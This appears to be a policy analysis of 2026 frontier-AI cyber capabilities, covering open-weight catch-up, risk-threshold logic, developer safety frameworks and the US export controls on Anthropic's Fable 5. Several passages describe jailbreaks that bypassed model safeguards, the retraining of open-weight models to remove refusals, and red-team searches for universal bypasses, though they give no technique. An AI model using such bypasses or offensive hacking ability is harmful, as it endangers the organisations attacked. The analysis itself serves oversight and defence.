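OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag is four to seven months, as in AISI's July study, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. If the lag is ten months, the longest AISI measured in 2025, the match would come in July 2027.

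Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC has made a similar but vaguer forecast. According to Help Net Security, he put the lag at four to six months and said that open-weight models would probably have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. A lag of four to six months would mean January to March, but naming the whole year is wiser because the forecast would still be right if the lag were 15 months.

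However, the lag may change. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Epoch's index is right, GLM-5.3 had not fully matched them by late August, when the lag behind Mythos Preview already exceeded four months. GPT-6 Astra made another large jump.

Progress at the frontier may also be speeding up. AISI said in December that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, an open-weight model five months behind can handle tasks about half as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, a model with the same lag could handle tasks less than a third as long. Open-weight developers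 would therefore have to speed up too to stay five months behind.

Release decisions could change the measured lag in either direction. If a closed developer spends longer testing a finished model before selling it, rivals have more time to catch up and the measured lag shrinks, even though nobody has built anything faster. If Z.ai or Moonshot decided its next model was too dangerous to publish, or a government blocked its release, the lag would grow even if the company had matched GPT-6 Astra internally.

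The forecasts also do not specify what counts as a match. GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but stalled on the range, and Kimi K3 got a third of the points on ExploitBench without completing an exploit. An open-weight model could equal GPT-6 Astra on short tasks in early 2027 and still fail Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, for some months. Attackers who rely on unpatched software and default passwords would not need a model that can succeed on Zero Energy.

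## When does a concern about one model apply to another?

Suppose an open-weight model does match GPT-6 Astra in 2027. Many people will conclude that it is at least as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, and some will want to stop its release. Their reasoning would probably follow this argument, in which A is the earlier model and B the later one:

1. A's cyber ability, given who can use A and how well its safeguards work, creates an unacceptable risk.
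2. B has at least the same cyber ability.
3. B's access limits and safeguards are no tighter than A's.
4. Defences have not improved enough since A to make a difference.
5. Therefore B's risk is unacceptable too.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true and "risk" means the total harm expected from a model compared with having no AI at all. But arguing only that B scores as well as A supports just one of those premises.

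The argument can't show that B is safe, either. If B is less capable than A, premise 2 is false, but B could still be more dangerous because it is cheaper or has no working safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's simulated network attack, but a full attempt cost about a dollar and nobody can withdraw the model.

### What each premise needs

The judgement about A may be wrong. OpenAI held back GPT-2 over a danger that proved exaggerated, and a rival that withheld its own model for the same reason would have repeated the mistake. The judgement also applies to a particular kind of release. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too risky to release to the general public, but not to vetted partners. That judgement supports a conclusion about B only if B will be open to the general public.

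Premise 1 needs evidence of uplift (how much more attackers achieve with A than without it) and of how well A's safeguards hold. It also needs a judgement about how much harm is too much, so people who fully agree about what a model can do can still disagree about whether its risk is acceptable. Two OpenAI documents set this threshold differently. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on dangerous abilities, concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the highest cyber level has almost the same wording in both.

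To check premise 2, testers need to compare the two models fairly, with safeguards off, at the stage of an attack that caused the concern. In May, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones but built no complete V8 exploits in the standard setup. The concern about attacks on small office networks therefore carried over to GPT-5.5, but the concern about browser exploits mostly did not. A result where B falls short of A is weaker evidence than one where B matches A, and OpenAI treats any single capability test as a lower bound.

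Testing premise 3 requires the same people to try the same methods against both models' safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are equally capable, but the premise is false for Fable 5 because of its filters. An open-weight model B will nearly always satisfy the premise, since users can remove its refusals. Whether the premise holds can also change after release, when a developer improves a filter or someone publishes a way around it.

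Checking premise 4 requires measuring, before A's release and again before B's, how quickly organisations install fixes, how many of the flaws A found are still open, and how often defenders catch intruders. The 2026 evidence is patchy. By April, maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, and in June Anthropic still called repair a bottleneck, but neither fact shows how hard an ordinary company is to attack. If B finds mostly the same flaws as A, and A's users have repaired them, B is less dangerous than A was. If B has different strengths, it may find flaws A missed.

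A small improvement in defences would not be enough. The hypothetical ransomware crew that used a model to make 200 attempts a month still had six times as many intrusions as it had without the model, even when its success rate was halved.

### Equal ability supports opposite conclusions

If models A and B are alike in ability, access and safeguards, it seems fair to treat them alike, but that could mean restricting both or releasing both. If A is restricted and B is already on sale, A's developer can argue that restricting A achieves little. Anthropic made this kind of argument in 2026 when it claimed that rivals offered the same ability. An official can cite the same test results to argue that B should be restricted too, because A is.

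Which side is right depends partly on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. Suppose attackers can expect 0.5 intrusions a month without AI, 6 with either model alone, and 6.5 with both, because each model can break into a few targets that defeat the other. (The numbers are invented.)

| Expected intrusions per month | B withheld | B available |
|---|---|---|
| A withheld | 0.5 | 6 |
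| A available | 6 | 6.5 |

B adds 5.5 intrusions a month if A is withheld but only 0.5 if A is freely available, even though B is the same in both cases.

Once both models are out, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent only half an intrusion a month. But the two models together have added six a month, so if regulators accept this excuse from both developers, nobody is held responsible for the other five. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides such a total by averaging what each model adds over the possible orders of release. Here each model would get (5.5 + 0.5) / 2, or 3 intrusions a month. That is a reasonable way to share the blame, but it doesn't measure what a developer's own decision would change.

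B's developer usually has to decide without knowing what will happen to A. If it thinks A will be withheld with probability q, the number of intrusions it should expect B to add is

5.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 5q

At q = 0.2 this is 1.5 a month, three times the figure that assumes A is certain to be available. The formula also assumes that B's release has no effect on A. If A's developer lifts its restrictions because B is on sale, intrusions rise from 0.5 to 6.5 a month, an increase of six that results from B's release.

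The benefit of withholding a model also depends on how soon others release an equivalent. Suppose A is withheld and an equally good open-weight model will appear in five months. Withholding B until then prevents 27.5 intrusions, and after that it prevents about 0.5 a month. The expectation that someone else will release such a model is therefore a good reason to lift a restriction eventually, but the restriction is still useful in the meantime.

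The table leaves out defenders. If defenders could use B to prevent one intrusion a month, releasing B while A is freely available would lower the monthly total from 6 to 5.5. If A were withheld, the same help would only reduce the total from 6 to 5, which is ten times what attackers managed without AI.

### How accepted risk can creep upward

The main objection to marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that adds no more than 0.5 intrusions a month to what attackers can already achieve. With A on the market, B passes. A slightly better model, C, raises the total from 6.5 to 7 and also passes. After ten such releases, starting with B, the total is 11, although the regulator never approved an increase of more than 0.5.

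Fixed thresholds are meant to prevent this. If the regulator instead compared attackers using each model with attackers who have no AI, and allowed no model to add more than two intrusions a month, A, B and C would all fail, regardless of whether A or B came first.

A threshold can shift over time if its baseline isn't fixed. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber thresholds don't name a year. A model can reach the lower cyber threshold by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". If "existing" means existing on the day of release, a model released after an equally capable rival has no bottleneck left to remove. Similarly, the lowest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources". Downloadable models are arguably a public resource, so as they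 improve, a closed model could improve with them and stay in the lowest tier. OpenAI probably doesn't intend either reading, since the rest of the definitions describe what a model can do. But a company under commercial pressure could adopt them without changing the definitions.

Fixed thresholds also have a weakness, because rivals may ignore them. If model A is freely available, a threshold that blocks model B keeps intrusions at 6 a month instead of letting them rise to 6.5, but defenders lose whatever help B would have given them.

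Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Earlier versions promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In version 3.4 (2026), Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

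The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Both points have force. A commitment that won't be kept protects no one, but making it conditional on what rivals do gives them less reason to commit themselves.

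Developers could avoid the problem by agreeing on thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive and president have proposed common standards. Under these, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI says it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

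OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. An agreed cyber threshold would also need cyber tests, because perplexity measures general skill, and general scores did not predict that Mythos Preview would build 18 complete V8 exploits when GPT-5.5 built none.

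### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for hacking. A model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

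*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also points out that AI may greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. This is a gap because a model that made a skilled team of attackers ten times as productive might stay below a threshold that is mostly about automation.

OpenAI partly makes up for the vagueness by applying the levels cautiously. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol was still at High six months later.

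This caution is sensible, but a shared High rating does not establish that B has at least A's ability. A precautionary High means only that a model may have the ability. The label also covers a wide range, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol, so two models rated High may differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them.

GPT-6 Astra went through both stages within a month. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In tests led by human experts, Astra had built a chain of exploits for a hardened browser that let it run commands on the computer when a web file was opened. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI reports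 that Astra also found and used two zero-days in a separate exploit test.

This evidence is impressive, but the definition of Critical requires exploits for "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. AISI's Zero Energy results later gave some support for the other route to Critical, in which a model carries out a new attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. In that test, however, the models started inside the network and faced no security team.

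Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't set out that standard, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI said again in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, it judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It described those safeguards in some detail, but outsiders can't use the 2025 framework to check whether they are good enough for a Critical model.

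OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI judged that Astra would be too dangerous without strong safeguards but acceptable with them. If an open-weight model matches Astra in 2027, only the judgement that it would be too dangerous without strong safeguards will apply to it.

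OpenAI also did not assume that because Astra was acceptable, its successor would be too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to validate this. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the same conditions.

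The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents a race in which each company undercuts the other. But it ties the minimum to the least careful developer. For an open-weight model, that minimum is close to nothing, because users can train away the model's refusals and almost any filter on a closed model protects better. The main limit is therefore the condition about overall risk. That condition considers only the risk a release adds, so it could allow the same upward creep if OpenAI applied it to one release after another.

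A rival may already have come close to triggering this provision. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on AISI's narrow hacking tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High. This result probably falls short of rigorous confirmation, partly because the High rating was a precaution. In any case, OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyber ability. Its table covers two levels of chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would therefore not cross a cyber threshold at Anthropic, while OpenAI would have to decide whether it was High or Critical. Anthropic can still restrict such a model. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that it remains free to pause development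 whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

The policy limits how Anthropic may use arguments from marginal risk. If the company decides that AI systems like its own create a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose the same risk, it must publish a comparison with those rivals, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. These rules would not stop the level of accepted risk from rising gradually, but they would make the rise easier for outsiders to notice.

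Anthropic's commitment to delay a model while the company has a clear lead offers little protection against hacking. The commitment applies only to models that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, so a model could be far better than every rival's at building exploits without triggering it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) sets its cyber threshold at a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. This is closer to what matters than a test score, but it requires an estimate of uplift, for which the evidence is weakest. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind recommends its protections to the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on what others do.

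### Carrying over a clean bill of health

These rules all extend a concern from one model to another, but developers more often want to extend a finding that a model is acceptable. If model A is acceptable, model B is no more capable, and B's access and safeguards are at least as tight, then B should be acceptable too. OpenAI already reasons this way about its own models. When it fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below High, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the resulting model unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability.

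The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets out a formal procedure for comparing a new model's risks with those of an earlier one. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, or know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk. The developer then gets a lighter assessment and does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

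The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. It has this knowledge of its own earlier models but would find it hard to get for a rival's closed model. OpenAI therefore could not simply have claimed that GPT-5.5 was similar to Mythos Preview, and that restriction seems right. The procedure's main weakness is its use of lightweight benchmarks. Two models could score equally on knowledge questions or easy capture-the-flag tasks even though only one of them can build a complete exploit, so for cyber risk the procedure is reliable only if it includes tests hard enough to reveal that difference.

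### How Meta compared its model with its peers

Meta justified publishing the weights of Code World Model (CWM), a coding model with 32 billion parameters, by comparing it with three well-known open-weight models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that CWM adds no frontier risks beyond those already present. The table shows the cyber results. In the three columns after the knowledge questions, a success means that at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

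| Model | Knowledge questions | Cybench puzzles | Practice machines taken over | Program exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 12 |

Meta rated the risk "moderate", which seems reasonable given these results. CWM never beat the best of its peers, and it would also have stayed below a fixed threshold. One of the two outcomes Meta worries about is the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network, and CWM could not take over even one practice machine when testers gave it hints and the answers to steps it failed.

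The method would be much less reassuring for a stronger model. If the peers in the table could all take over corporate networks, a new model that could do the same would add nothing "beyond" them, and Meta could publish it by the same reasoning. Meta's three peers all date from 2025, and better open-weight models were available by May 2026. Using older peers made the comparison stricter, because a new model passes only if it adds nothing beyond what those weaker models can do. A company that updated its list of peers every few months would relax its standard each time.

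Equal totals also don't show that two models can do the same things. CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10 Cybench puzzles, but CWM solved two of medium difficulty and Qwen3-Coder only one. An attacker can download both, so to estimate what CWM adds, Meta would need to count the tasks that CWM solved and none of its peers could. That number can't be worked out from the totals.

Meta limited each attempt to 15 minutes with two basic tools and did not test versions of the model retrained for misuse. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is the most doubtful assumption in Meta's report because anyone can download the weights, so one expert could retrain the model and share the result.

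### Which mistake is worse?

A developer that is unsure whether B is dangerous can make two mistakes. It can restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one. Let p be the probability that B is dangerous, L the loss from releasing it if it is, and C the loss from restricting it if it isn't. Restricting B is the better choice if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or in other words if

p > C / (C + L)

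Suppose each intrusion costs its victim $100,000, and restricting a harmless B costs defenders and other users $50,000 a month. If A is withheld, releasing a dangerous B adds 5.5 intrusions a month, so L is $550,000 and the developer should restrict B if p is above about 8%. If A is freely available, L is $50,000 and the cut-off rises to 50%. If the developer thinks p is 20%, it should restrict B when A is withheld and release B when A is freely available, even though the evidence about B is the same. OpenAI acts when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. This makes most sense when a wrong release would do far more harm than a wrong restriction.

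It also matters whether the developer can undo the mistake. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse is relatively low-stakes for models on a developer's servers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer can then withdraw the model. That is less reassuring if a model can take over a network in an afternoon, but it is still an advantage over open weights, which can't be withdrawn. Suppose one more month of testing would show whether an open-weight B is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous B would add 5.5 intrusions a month for a year. L is then $6.6 million, and the month of testing is worth its $50,000 cost if the chance of danger is above about 0.8%.

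The two mistakes harm different people. Restricting a harmless model hurts defenders outside the approved group, who find fewer flaws in their own systems, and ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could interrupt work unrelated to security. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues against both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest abilities to a few selected organisations, because a country's security depends on a wide range of defenders. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to those defenders, but it is right about who loses out. Developers also have to spend computing power on safeguards, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much as the inference it monitors.

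When a developer releases a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as a hacked freight company and the customers whose bank details it holds. A developer that counts only its own losses will restrict too little, because it will count the sales it loses to restrictions but not the ransoms other people pay. A regulator may restrict too much, because the public will blame it for an attack carried out with a model it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it for a flaw that went unrepaired because defenders couldn't use the model.

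## Did governments treat similar models alike in 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls, three days after Anthropic released them. GPT-5.5, which had done almost as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network attack, stayed on sale. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit access to its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These decisions could reflect the models' abilities, their safeguards, the timing of their releases or the government's relations with the two companies.

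### The June directive

Commerce's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models. This included foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The reported reason was that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

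Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

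Accounts conflict about the hours before the letter. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. Fortune (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who says there was no earlier warning. Another source told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5, and that nobody had objected.

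The legal basis was new too. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for certain exports and does not bind others. It cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the military-intelligence concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

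Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought Commerce didn't yet have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

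The directive did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the country where a model is made can withdraw that access within days.

### Was the same ability already on sale?

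Anthropic argued on the day of the directive that other models, including GPT-5.5, could produce what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic lists could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5.

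If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic also objected to the standard of withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model resist every bypass, in which case applying that standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, put the administration's case in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls only after Amodei refused. Sacks considers any bypass that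 lets people operate a cyberweapon serious. His account of the refusal relies on what he had heard from people inside and outside government.

An administration official told Axios that other models had not been treated the same way because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, so the administration did not see them as national security threats. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first.

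Anthropic and Sacks were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared what the models had produced, while Sacks worried about what else a bypass might unlock. Someone who defeats all of Fable 5's safeguards gets access to Mythos 5, whereas doing the same to GPT-5.5 only gives access to GPT-5.5 itself, which had built no complete V8 exploits in the standard setup. The same minor result could therefore be a warning sign in Fable 5 and unimportant in GPT-5.5.

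This is the best argument for treating the two models differently, but its strength depends on how likely it was that someone could extend the narrow bypass into a complete one. Suppose a complete bypass of Fable 5 would lead to five more intrusions a month than a complete bypass of GPT-5.5 (an invented number). The expected difference would be half an intrusion a month if the narrow bypass had a 10% chance of leading to a complete one, but negligible if the chance was 0.1%. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which doesn't help to estimate this chance.

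Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter that more than 40 people had signed by 14 June, including security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders when no real risk justified it.

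SC Media reported that the letter also called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The second claim went too far, since Stamos himself told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack chain. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The claim weakens the letter's complaint about defenders too, because if other models were just as good, defenders could have switched to them and lost little.

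### Which claims had anyone checked?

Anthropic tested its own claim that other models could do the same as Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which she had received from Anthropic, and thought the government's response was disproportionate. Stamos reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. These are informed opinions, but neither person is reported to have repeated the tests, and both had signed the letter.

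AISI and the US government were among the outsiders who looked for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This judgement is notable because CAISI is part of the department that had imposed the controls, but it comes to us through Anthropic.

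Independent results partly support the administration's claim that no other model was comparable to Mythos. Only Mythos Preview had built complete V8 exploits in the standard setup, though a member of the public would have had to get past Fable 5's filters to do the same.

The allegation with the least support involves China. The news site Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. No public evidence has confirmed the suspicion, but if it was correct, it would help explain why Commerce cited foreign military intelligence and why the directive included Mythos 5 at all.

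### How access came back

The vetted users of Mythos 5 regained access first. On 26 June, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored the model for some US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline because anyone could use it, even though it had much stronger safeguards.

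Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the following day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

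To protect the model, Anthropic had already trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This part of the settlement also affects programmers, because the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

The company also made four commitments to the government:

- to give government testers early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
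- to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security across the industry

Some of this continued earlier work, since Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years. The published accounts don't show which of these steps persuaded Commerce. Sacks had said in June that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the bypass. The outcome is consistent with that, but also with the administration mainly wanting a larger role in future releases.

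Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. A scale like this could help officials treat similar cases alike, though it would apply to the models of the companies writing it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. That criterion compares a bypass with existing tools, so the same bypass would score lower each year as other models improved.

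### The order on early review

The process that soon affected OpenAI began before the dispute over Fable 5, when President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order opens with a commitment not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasises the defence of the government's own computer systems.

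The important part of the executive order for developers is a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, says the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber ability to determine which models are covered. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August.

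A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Rivals in this field can catch up within weeks, so a delay of close to 90 days would have been long.

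The order states that it does not authorise licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird. Ten days later, Commerce demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence under a different law. This didn't formally contradict the order, which left existing export powers in place. But other developers could reasonably suspect that refusing to take part might have consequences. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the June letter amounted to a licensing regime in practice.

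### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the model's capabilities to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, was releasing it first to a small group of trusted partners. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put the number of partners at roughly 20. Two days before the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Lutnick.

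It's not entirely clear how much control the government had over the list of partners. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that officials had approved each partner individually, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

The request was reasonable if the administration meant what it had said about the bar set by Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reports OpenAI's claim that Sol matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of known V8 flaws, with about a third as many output tokens. In tests against the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and exploit components but did not build a full working exploit on its own.

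These two findings are compatible. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and covers only one part of Chrome, but attacking a whole browser also requires getting past its other defences. "Matched" is also ambiguous, because Sol could have equalled Mythos Preview's average score with fewer complete exploits.

OpenAI's announcement used its own figures, but an outside evaluator produced a similar comparison. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* included CyScenarioBench. A later report gave Sol's success rate on that benchmark as 27%, close to Mythos Preview's 29.2%. The test conditions may have differed, but the two models were probably in the same class.

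OpenAI rated Sol High but not Critical in its system card, and had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal bypasses. The company still held the model back when the government asked. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from defenders.

The executive order's process was not yet fully in place when OpenAI began the preview, so officials and the company had to improvise. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement. The public had waited 19 days for Fable 5 to return. The delays were fairly similar, but Anthropic's customers lost a model they were already using, while OpenAI's only waited for a new one.

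### From Kimi K3 to the end of the year

The US government had much less control over the Chinese models that followed. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. They published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Publishing the results gave defenders a warning but did not stop the release. An American licence requirement would have had little effect on Moonshot, a Chinese company releasing its own model.

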